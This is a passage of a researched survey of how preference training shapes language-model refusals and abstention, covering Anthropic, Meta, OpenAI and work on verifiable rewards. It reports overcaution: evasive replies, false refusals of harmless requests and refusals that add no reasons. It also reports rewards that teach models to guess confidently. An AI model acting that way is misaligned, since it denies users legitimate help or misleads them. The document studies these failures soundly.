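Early in the project, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of those comparisons. When Anthropic's researchers judged about 320 pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unusually hard, since the reward model also did worse on it than on the full test set. They give no separate agreement figure for refusals.

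The helpfulness and red-teaming data conflicted sharply. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at predicting which response was less harmful, and one trained only on red-teaming comparisons did far worse than chance on helpfulness. Accuracy below chance means that the features that won in one task tended to lose in the other. A reward model trained on a mixture could do well on both, perhaps by first identifying the kind of request. Large models were better at learning both tasks. Giving the harmlessness data ten times as much weight cut accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model, which had 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for the largest.

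The reward model learned to favour safety refusals, but not admissions of ignorance. In one test pair, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search, while the other explains the system confidently but gets several facts wrong. The reward model strongly preferred the wrong explanation. In its three most confident mistakes on this set of tests, it preferred a polished but misleading answer to an admission of ignorance. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading explanation, and Bai and colleagues note that the reward model had been trained only on text written by models, which may explain why it erred so badly.

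### Why the assistant became evasive

Early in the project, many versions of the assistant gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. Some recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced the problem to the red-teaming data. A reply such as "I can't answer that" contains nothing harmful, so hardly any other response can beat it. It is also easier to learn than being helpful, because the model only has to recognise a harmful request. When the assistant's replies to red-teaming prompts were scoring near the top of the range in the comparison data, its helpfulness scores were still in the middle of their range.

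Having workers pick the worse response also meant that conversations tended to get worse, because each chat continued from the response the worker had picked. As a result, the data rarely showed a good reply to a persistent attacker. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the user out of it. They had tried asking workers to pick the least harmful response, but some found it confusing to do this while trying to provoke harm. They eventually used a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which partly solved the problem.

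The KL penalty did little to limit how far the assistant drifted towards evasion. Its coefficient was 0.001 and the divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to moving a preference from 50% to about 52.5%. If training had reached the optimum for this coefficient, a 70% preference for refusing would have multiplied the odds of a refusal by $e^{850}$, which no real training run approaches. The length of training therefore limited the drift more than the penalty did.

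### A new standard for refusals in Constitutional AI

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe the method that Anthropic developed next and later used for Claude. They concluded that the earlier assistant was evasive because crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. They wanted the new assistant to decline harmful requests but always explain its objection.

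The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. The model answers a harmful prompt, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic wrote 16 such principles and used the rewritten answers for supervised fine-tuning. Next, a language model compared pairs of responses under similar principles, one of which was to prefer what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. Anthropic trained the reward model on the resulting 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, together with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People chose the principles but no longer labelled individual responses as harmful.

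Anthropic also changed its instructions to the crowdworkers who evaluated the finished models. If two responses were equally harmless, crowdworkers were to choose the one that engaged with the request and explained the problem over the evasive one. The new instructions applied only to these evaluations. For comparison, Anthropic also trained assistants on the older human judgments of harm, so those assistants were evaluated by a different standard from the one used in their training.

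Anthropic converted the workers' choices into Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a higher score means more wins. In the earlier study, an assistant trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored far higher on harmlessness than one trained only for helpfulness. Under the new instructions, the gap was much smaller. The instructions may not fully explain the smaller gap, because Anthropic had also improved its pretrained models and found its crowdworkers through a different company.

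Late in training, the harmlessness score of the assistant trained on the older human judgments fell. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues suspect that the assistant was becoming more evasive. Another measure, which estimated the harmfulness of each conversation on a scale from 0 to 4, showed the same assistant becoming less harmful as training went on. Its refusals had become the kind that workers were instructed to mark down, but they had not become dangerous.

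The assistant trained by the new method was almost never evasive, and crowdworkers rated it more harmless than the older ones. That comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method because the workers, much like RUL's panel, were told to prefer the quality it was designed to produce. After too much training, the assistant could also be overly harsh, or add phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to red-teaming prompts.

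### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta handled the conflict between helpfulness and safety by training a separate reward model for each, as Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Llama 2*. As at Anthropic, annotators wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour, but they then picked the *safest* response. Under Meta's guidelines, a good response should deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, and give further information if possible. After only a few thousand examples of such responses, the model's safe replies were often more detailed than the average annotator's, so Meta switched entirely to comparisons between responses. It eventually collected more than 1.4 million of them, counting both helpfulness and safety.

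Meta excluded from the safety data any pair where the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, reasoning that people would prefer safer responses anyway. The data therefore contained no pair in which an unsafe answer was preferred to a refusal. Of the remaining pairs, 18% had a safe response preferred to an unsafe one, 47% had two safe responses, and 35% had two unsafe ones.

The safety reward model picked the right response in 94% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, but in only 57% of pairs where both were safe. It was therefore good at telling a refusal from a dangerous answer, but probably little better than chance at telling a considerate refusal from a curt one, since two refusals normally both count as safe.

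During reinforcement learning, every response received a safety score $R_s$ and a helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1. A simple rule decided which one counted:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a safety tag, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta had tagged the prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. The threshold of 0.15 was meant to catch unsafe responses to the other prompts. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses that scored below it were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of unsafe responses. The table applies the rule to three responses for which Touvron and colleagues give both scores.

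| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Score that counts if the prompt has a tag | Score that counts if it has none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to help sell customers cars that don't run | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Explanation of how a Ponzi scheme works | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| Insulting jokes for a comedy roast | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The refusal scores 0.95 or 0.20 depending on the prompt's label. This is sensible when the label is right, because it discourages refusals of ordinary requests and encourages refusals of dangerous ones. But if a harmless request looks dangerous enough to be tagged, the helpfulness score is ignored. The model then gets no reward for being useful and no penalty for a false refusal, as long as the safety model scores the refusal highly.

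### More safety data, more false refusals

Touvron and colleagues tested how the amount of safety data affects false refusals. They trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. They then used a classifier to detect false refusals on the ordinary helpfulness test set and on 210 borderline prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas crack", which is a sweet. They did not count refusals for lack of ability or knowledge.

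The false refusal rate on ordinary prompts rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight in roughly 16,000 prompts. On borderline prompts it rose from 15% to 27%, or from about 32 refusals to 57, an increase that is unlikely to be due to chance. The mean helpfulness score hardly changed, because eight refusals barely affect an average over thousands of ordinary prompts. A developer who looked only at that average would have concluded that the extra safety data had no drawbacks.

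The Llama 2 paper gives the example of a question about the taste of "sex in a pan", which is a dessert. The version trained with no safety data wrongly described it as a spicy Thai dish of fish or meat. The version trained with all the safety data gave a false refusal, warning the user that sexual activity with a pan is neither appropriate nor safe. The second answer scored higher on safety (0.92, up from 0.53) and lower on helpfulness (0.07, down from 0.18). If the model didn't know the dessert, it should have said so, but neither version did.

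This experiment shows the effect of safety data, which is not quite the effect of RLHF. Touvron and colleagues describe the data as part of the RLHF phase, but they say they trained the six versions by the procedure in their section on supervised fine-tuning. They came closer to isolating reinforcement learning when they compared two checkpoints, one trained with adversarial prompts in the RLHF phase and one without. Safety scores were higher with the adversarial prompts, and helpfulness scores were about the same. However, the scores came from the same Meta reward models that supplied the rewards in training, rather than from people.

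### What a bare refusal is worth

Human raters judged the finished Llama 2-Chat models and several competitors on about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Three raters scored each response from 1 to 5, where 5 meant safe and very helpful, 3 meant safe but unhelpful or with some other major flaw, and 1 or 2 meant a safety violation. Touvron and colleagues mainly reported the percentage of responses that most raters scored as violations. By that measure, a bare refusal is as good as a thoughtful one, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

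Falcon, an open model from Abu Dhabi, had a violation rate of 3.88%, close to the 4.45% of the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its mean rating was much lower. It usually wrote only a sentence or two and received many ratings of 3.

The raters agreed much more about safety than about helpfulness. They averaged 0.92 on an agreement statistic (1 is perfect agreement) when judging the safety of Llama 2-Chat's responses, but only 0.37 to 0.55 when comparing the helpfulness of two models. The rarity of violations may explain part of the difference, since agreement was lower for models with more violations. Touvron and colleagues also warn that Meta's content standards probably favoured its own model.

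None of these evaluations measured trust. Anthropic's workers chose the more helpful or more harmful response, and Meta's raters scored safety violations and chose the better of two responses. The safety ratings are also a poor measure of false refusals, because few adversarial prompts are harmless requests.

The ratings reflect the instructions given to annotators. A bare refusal was almost impossible to beat in Anthropic's first red-teaming task, but it lost to an equally harmless explanation in the *Constitutional AI* evaluations. Meta's raters could give one a 3 out of 5 without counting it as a violation. Newer instructions also vary, and OpenAI has since used "safe completions" to move away from treating refusal as the goal.

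In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) annotated helpfulness and safety separately for models that take images as well as text. Their safety scale runs from −3 to 3. A basic refusal without guidance gets 0 or 1, while one with stronger advice gets 2 or 3. Even on safety alone, then, a bare refusal is rated acceptable but clearly worse than one with stronger advice.

Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, asked 20 people to pick the best and worst of four responses. They told participants that declining a harmful request is usually better than going along with it. They used the survey to check an AI model's preference labels, not to train a model. If annotators followed the same advice when labeling training data, a reward model could learn when to refuse but not how to refuse well, because the advice leaves annotators to decide what makes one refusal better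 than another. On Ji and colleagues' scale, by contrast, a refusal must offer some guidance to earn a top score.

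## OpenAI's change from refusals to safe completions

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method trains a model to be as helpful as possible without giving unsafe information, and refusals earn more reward when they offer guidance. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains the method and reports that human reviewers found the resulting models safer and more helpful than models trained to refuse.

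### The refusal boundary and rule-based rewards

OpenAI's earlier models learned a refusal boundary, so they either answered a request fully or refused it, depending on its apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with o3, a reasoning model from earlier in 2025. It fully answered a technical question about setting off fireworks from a distance. When they asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words, it refused in a single sentence, even though the information would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

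The boundary between answering and refusing works worst for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful uses and are common in biology and cybersecurity. If the only options are a full answer and a refusal, a developer must either turn away students and researchers or give dangerous details to anyone whose request sounds innocent.

OpenAI first tried to place the boundary more accurately. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method that, according to OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, the company developed for GPT-4. A written policy specifies which requests the model should fulfil, which it should refuse briefly, and which need a gentler refusal, such as requests about self-harm. A language model then answers yes-or-no questions about each response, such as whether it apologises or criticises the user.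 The probability of each "yes" becomes a feature $\phi_i$, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{help}}$ comes from a reward model trained on human judgments of helpfulness alone. The researchers fit the weights $w_i$ so that the total reward ranks responses in the same order as the policy does.

Mu and colleagues compared rule-based rewards with training on human safety judgments. The annotators had detailed guidelines and months of practice, but the first model trained on their judgments refused every harmless request in the test set. The data contained too few examples of harmless requests for which annotators ranked refusals low. After the researchers fixed the data, the model still refused 15% of harmless requests, compared with 3% for the model trained with rule-based rewards.

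The model trained with rules was less safe, however. OpenAI researchers, who did not know which model had written each response, judged 2.7% of its responses unsafe, compared with none from the model trained on human safety judgments. The 2.7% seems to be a share of all responses, about four-fifths of which were to harmless requests. If all the unsafe responses were to harmful requests, the rule-trained model responded unsafely to about one in seven harmful requests.

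### Three kinds of response

Safe-completion training keeps the two phases, SFT and reinforcement learning. It builds on deliberative alignment, the method OpenAI used for o3, which teaches a model to reason about a written safety policy before answering. To create SFT examples, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a prompt and the relevant part of the policy, and tells it to choose one of three responses:

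- a direct answer, if the request is harmless;
- a safe completion, which gives general guidance without operational detail, if the policy restricts the content but does not ban it;
- a refusal with redirection, which gives a brief reason and constructive alternatives, if even a partial answer would be unsafe.

Another model discards the examples with unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the new model on the remaining reasoning and answers but leaves the policy out of the prompt, so the model has to learn to apply the policy without seeing it.

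OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The old version required a refusal whenever a request sought, or closely resembled, advice on wrongdoing. The test is now whether the response would make harm materially easier. Someone who asks how car thieves work can now get an overview of well-known methods. But if a user states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

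### Why an informative refusal earns more

In the reinforcement learning phase, one reward model scores how safe a response is ($s$) and another how helpful it is ($h$), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

$$r = h \times s$$

A response that follows the policy gets a safety score of 1, a serious violation gets 0, and a mild or borderline violation gets something in between. A response can get a high helpfulness score by helping either directly or indirectly. Direct help means doing what the user asked. Indirect help means serving the user's wellbeing or underlying goals in another way, for example by explaining a refusal clearly and suggesting a safe alternative.

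Suppose a user asks for detailed instructions that the policy forbids. With invented scores, three possible responses might compare like this:

| Response | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $h \times s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Full, unsafe answer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Refusal with a reason and safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |

The informative refusal gets the highest reward because it is the only response that scores reasonably well on both measures. Adding the scores instead of multiplying them would work less well, since the bare refusal would get 1.1 and the unsafe answer 1.0, almost a tie. Meta's rule for Llama 2 counted only safety on prompts tagged as risky, so it would have given both refusals the same reward. Multiplying also discourages false refusals, because a full answer to a harmless request could score 1.0 on both measures and get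 a higher reward than even the most considerate refusal.

A slightly unsafe answer can still earn a higher reward than a safe one if it is helpful enough. If a fuller answer scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety, its reward would be 0.63, just above the informative refusal's 0.60. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness while adhering strictly to the policy, but the formula rules out only serious violations.

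This reinforcement learning is not RLHF in the strict sense, because the rewards come from models applying a written policy rather than from a model trained to predict people's choices. People wrote the policy and evaluated the finished models. Yuan and colleagues do not explain how OpenAI trained the helpfulness model, so human preferences may also have influenced the rewards indirectly.

### What the human reviewers found

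Yuan and colleagues tested two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair had the same architecture and training, except for the safety method. The production pair, o3 and the reasoning version of GPT-5, differed in many other ways too.

For the human evaluation, OpenAI drew 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour from ChatGPT traffic, including harmless, ambiguous and malicious ones. Three to five people reviewed each pair of responses, shown in random order, without knowing which model wrote which or seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated how likely each response was to enable harm, from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and chose the more helpful response or declared a tie. The table counts ratings of 2 and 3 as safe.

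| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Average safety rating (0 to 3) | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Helpfulness win rate | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The safety difference in the controlled pair is small but probably real. Yuan and colleagues appear to have treated every rating as independent in their significance test, although several people rated the same response. But even if every reviewer of a response had given it the same rating, leaving only 2,000 independent ratings per model, the averages would differ by about 2.5 standard errors.

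The helpfulness result is much stronger. Excluding ties, safe completion won about 64% of comparisons in each pair. GPT-5's other improvements over o3 therefore did not give it a larger advantage than the change of safety method gave in the controlled pair. Reviewers could choose an unsafe answer as the more helpful one, so the safe-completion models did not win simply because unsafe answers were excluded.

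Reviewers also answered a question about "balance" by choosing the response they preferred overall. They were encouraged to consider which one best combined being helpful with not facilitating harm. Ties were allowed but discouraged. Reviewers were much more likely to prefer the safe-completion model in both pairs. The question is closer to the decision a developer faces than separate ratings are, but each reviewer decided how much weight to give to safety.

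### How harmful the remaining mistakes were

Yuan and colleagues also examined the severity of unsafe responses. A grading model without access to the policy rated each response's harmfulness as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, it rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses as moderate or high, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 also gave fewer unsafe responses to these prompts. The controlled pair showed a similar shift towards milder harm.

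The human ratings are consistent with this result. In the controlled pair, the share of responses that reviewers rated 0 (clearly unsafe) was 33% lower with safe completion. It was 50% lower for GPT-5 than for o3. Training that penalises serious violations more than mild ones should have this effect.

Automated grading of helpfulness is weaker evidence. On malicious prompts, the safe-completion model in the controlled pair scored more than a point higher than its counterpart on a scale from 1 to 4. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale and a response with useful alternatives scores 3, and safe-completion training rewarded such alternatives. The higher score is therefore mostly evidence that the training worked, as were the ratings of RUL's explained refusals. The averages also include only responses graded safe, so they may be based on different prompts for the two models.

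### What the comparison isolates

The controlled pair is a better experiment than most in this field because the two models differ only in their safety training. But both went through SFT and reinforcement learning, so the result shows the effect of replacing one kind of safety training with another and does not show what reinforcement learning adds to SFT.

Safe-completion training changes both the reward and the SFT examples, so the effect of the new reward cannot be completely isolated. The revised policy may also have contributed to the gain in helpfulness. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether the refusal-trained model learned from the old policy or the new one. If it learned from the old one, some of the gain could have come from the new policy allowing the model to answer more questions.

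The human ratings also do not show whether people liked the refusals themselves, because Yuan and colleagues report the results for harmless, ambiguous and malicious prompts together. Safe completion could have won because it refused malicious requests more considerately, because it answered harmless ones more fully, or both. It was more helpful on malicious prompts in the automated grading, which suggests that better refusals contributed, but the human win rates do not show how much.

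OpenAI ran the study itself and took the prompts from its users' conversations, which outsiders cannot inspect. It sensibly withheld its policy from the reviewers, which kept them from rewarding compliance with OpenAI's rules. But they had to judge the danger without those rules, and OpenAI had recruited them for their record on knowledge work, not for expertise in weapons or cybercrime. A non-specialist can easily miss a dangerous detail in a technical answer, or mark a harmless answer as unsafe because the subject sounds alarming.

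OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a different test, in which 25 specialists with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement tried to get help planning violent attacks. Without knowing which model was which, they judged GPT-5 safer than o3 in 65.1% of comparisons. OpenAI attributes the result to the amount of detail in the responses and to safe-completion training. This finding supports the non-specialists' judgement on one dangerous subject, although the models again differed in other ways.

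None of the questions in the human evaluation was about trust. The reviewers were also reading other people's requests, and someone whose own question gets only a partial answer may react differently.

### Complaints about GPT-5 and later OpenAI models

The gains did not extend to every subject. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that GPT-5 gave significantly more harmful responses in ChatGPT than its predecessor, GPT-4o. The group attributed this to safe completions, which it said prevented unsafe responses less effectively than the earlier refusals, according to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025). Landymore's *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* reports that the problem was worst for suicide, self-harm and eating disorders.

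This finding does not directly contradict Yuan and colleagues. They compared GPT-5 with o3, and their results covered illicit behaviour, erotic content, hate and sensitive information, but not self-harm. Partial answers may be riskier on self-harm, where even general information can hurt someone in distress. The campaign group's comparison also does not isolate the effect of safe completion, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in much more than their safety training.

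The *GPT-5 System Card* reports that the faster, non-reasoning version of GPT-5 did significantly better than GPT-4o on requests about illegal activity, an improvement OpenAI credits to safe completions. It did significantly worse on threatening hate and exploitative sexual content, though OpenAI's researchers judged the violations in the sexual category to be of low severity. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this update reduced unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65% to 80%.

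Later models seem to be about as safe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports results similar to those of earlier reasoning models on difficult prompts, except for gore. OpenAI also replayed real conversations using GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, and forecast that it would break OpenAI's content rules about as often as GPT-5.5. The forecast rate of forbidden sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, while that of unacceptable mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, which followed later in 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

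OpenAI compares each model mainly with its recent predecessors, not with a refusal-trained version of the same model, so these comparisons cannot show whether safe completion kept its advantage over refusal training. OpenAI also warns that scores in different system cards are not generally comparable, because policies, graders and test sets change.

Whether a user is refused now also depends on safeguards separate from the model's training. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI added cybersecurity safeguards that block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that they can hinder legitimate users, and lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A user may therefore be refused even when the model itself would have given a safe completion.

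### Independent tests from 2026

*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 20 models respond consistently when the wording or apparent intent of a request changes, which was o3's problem with the fireworks question. The test used harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of 115 tasks, plus four paraphrases of each ambiguous version. Its main score multiplies helpfulness by safety, as OpenAI's reward does, but its safety score is either 0 or 1.

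GPT-5.4, a safe-completion model, scored highest with 0.56 out of 1, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which both scored 0.50. GPT-5.4 also generated the test prompts, which could have raised or lowered its score.

The wording of a request still mattered a great deal. The gap between GPT-5.4's best and worst scores on paraphrases of the same request averaged 0.27, but fell to 0.08 when Uppaal and colleagues counted only safe responses. Small changes in wording could therefore turn a safe response into an unsafe one. Across all 20 models, every paraphrase got a safe response in only 53% of cases, and in 25% only some did.

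Across the models, 58% of general answers that stayed on the topic of the ambiguous prompts were unsafe, compared with 52% of direct answers. Only 19% of responses were unsafe when the model turned the request into a safer task and helped with that. Models may give general answers mostly to the more dangerous prompts, so these figures do not prove that generality itself causes harm. Still, leaving out the steps often seems insufficient to make an answer safe, because an overview can reveal a weak point or explain how something works.

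Uppaal and colleagues also took the ambiguous prompts that models had answered unsafely and asked the same models what kind of response would be appropriate. GPT-5.4 stood out for often choosing a limited response or a refusal. This would fit training in which a model can earn more reward for helpfulness by committing a mild violation, but the experiment did not test that explanation. The grader was less reliable on ambiguous prompts. Its harm scores differed from the average human score by 0.78 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while a single human annotator typically differed from the others by 0.56.

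Counting refusals can be misleading for models trained this way. For *RefusalBench* (unrelated to Muhamed and colleagues' benchmark of the same name), Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) tested models on 15 biology prompts that they thought every model should refuse. GPT-5.5 refused in all 75 trials, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini refused in only 8. Their program looked mainly for refusal phrases near the start of a response, so it would not have counted a safe completion that withheld dangerous details without saying so. GPT-5.4 Mini may have given dangerous help in most trials, but its refusal rate does not establish that. Refusal rates also do not capture hedged, partial help, which 9 of 18 leading models often gave in response to dual-use requests in the benchmark's main test.

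## Rewarding "I don't know" by checking answers instead of asking people

For the many questions with known answers, a developer can reward a model for being right without asking people which response they prefer. A program or another language model compares each response with an answer key, and the developer sets the reward for abstaining relative to those for correct and wrong answers. A fluent guess then earns no extra reward for looking helpful. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It works much like RLHF, often with a KL penalty too, but a checker replaces the model of human preferences.

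### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average $p - (1-p)L$. That is more than the 0 points for abstaining exactly when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

| Penalty $L$ | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at $p = 0.6$ | Average score for answering at $p = 0.1$ |
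|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | −2.6 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, even a wild guess scores better on average than abstaining. A model that names a random date as a stranger's birthday scores about 1/365 on average, while one that says "I don't know" scores zero. Training on these scores therefore teaches the model to guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is why hallucinations survive training. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use such grading. The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale, but an admission of ignorance may still score below a passable answer that contains hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model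 the threshold $t$ in each question's instructions and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. (They give the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but their formula gives 3.)

A designer can also give abstentions a nonzero reward $a$, which moves the threshold to $(L+a)/(1+L)$. With $L = 1$ and $a = 0.3$, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 65%.

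### How reinforcement learning removes abstention

Training that rewards only correct answers suppresses abstention in practice. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models on maths problems that lack the information needed to solve them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, refused none of these problems on two test sets when its training had included none. When its training included unanswerable problems and rewarded only refusals on them, it refused 79% and 75%. Its accuracy on ordinary maths problems fell only from 43% to 40%. The same change did not work for a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model, which still refused at most 4%.

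AbstentionBench, which Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, is broader. It combines 20 datasets of questions that call for abstention for one of six reasons, such as a false premise, missing context or an answer nobody knows. Its main finding is in its subtitle, *Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions*. One example is R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, starting from the same base model as its general-purpose V3. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, report that on a set of multiple-choice questions R1 was more accurate than V3 (83.4% against 77.5%) but abstained on only 9.1% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 31.2% for V3. On questions drawn largely from AbstentionBench, the gap in abstention was smaller, at 52.2% for R1 against 58.4% for V3. The two models differ in other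 ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the difference.

The models may lose the tendency to abstain more than the ability to recognize when they should. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, studied Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba. Even when its written reasoning noted a missing premise, it invented an answer more than 40% of the time. It abstained on 47% of unanswerable questions, but on 75% when given a two-sentence instruction to abstain where appropriate. Li and Gu then used a single unanswerable problem, about the price of a phone call, to train the model to behave as if it had been given the instruction. Abstention rose to 86%, while false refusals rose from zero to 3.2% and accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. One example could hardly have taught the model to recognize missing premises from scratch.

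### TruthRL's penalty for errors

Before researchers rewarded abstention directly, some derived preferences from what the language model knew. In *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024), Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on preference pairs that favoured refusing questions beyond the language model's knowledge. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses no reward model. It gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above 50%.

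TruthRL uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If one of four responses is correct, one abstains and two are wrong, the average reward is −0.25, so training encourages the abstention, which scores 0. If abstentions scored −1 like errors, the average would be −0.5 and training would discourage the abstention as strongly as the errors. TruthRL's reward would also discourage the abstention if the other three responses were correct. The same reward can therefore make abstention more common on hard questions and less common on easy ones.

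Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from the CRAG benchmark and gave it retrieved documents. The table shows the results on CRAG's test questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| RLHF | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% | 57% |
| Xu and colleagues' method | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% | 62% |
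| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |

Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL lowered the share of correct answers by about 4 percentage points and the share of errors by 20. RLHF hardly changed how often the model abstained. Without retrieved documents, RLHF raised Llama's average error rate across four benchmarks from 53.1% to 57.8% and cut its correct answers from 32.1% to 20.7%.

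The main measure, which Wei and colleagues call truthfulness, is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. TruthRL's training rewards the same thing, so the method was bound to have an advantage on this measure. As with SALU, the fall in errors is still a real improvement, even though the training rewarded it.

### Abstain-R1 and the reason for abstaining

While TruthRL deals with facts the model may not know, Abstain-R1 deals mainly with questions that nobody could answer as asked, such as a request for the value of $x^2 + y$ that never defines $y$. On such questions, an answer earns 0, a bare "I don't know" earns 0.3, and an abstention that correctly identifies what is missing earns 1. A second language model checks the explanation against a reference. This reward depends on whether the reason is right, whereas RUL's informativeness score counted whether a refusal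 contained a reason.

On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. This discourages false refusals, but it also favours guessing over abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer. The reward therefore teaches the model to recognise defective questions, but does little to teach it to say when it doesn't know an answer.

Liang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with SFT and then reinforcement learning. Unlike Robinson and Rivera, they also report the refusals of the SFT-only version.

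| Version | Abstained on unanswerable questions | Abstained and correctly said what was missing | False refusals | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.4% | 0.6% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| SFT only | 51.9% | 37.0% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 55.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| No penalty for false refusals | 82.4% | 63.8% | 36.2% | 46.1% |
| No unanswerable training questions | 4.4% | 3.1% | 0.5% | 67.5% |

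Reinforcement learning raised the rate of justified abstentions by 16 points over SFT, but also raised false refusals by 3 points. Explanations improved too: the SFT version correctly identified the problem in 71% of its abstentions, and the final version did so in 81%.

More SFT, without reinforcement learning, could also raise the abstention rate. A version trained this way abstained on 78.4% of unanswerable questions, but it answered only 47.1% of answerable ones correctly and falsely refused 24.1% of them. The benefit of reinforcement learning here was a better balance between answering and abstaining. The model trained without unanswerable questions was ten points more accurate than Abstain-R1 but almost never abstained, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have chosen it over both other versions.

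### Precision and recall on AbstentionBench

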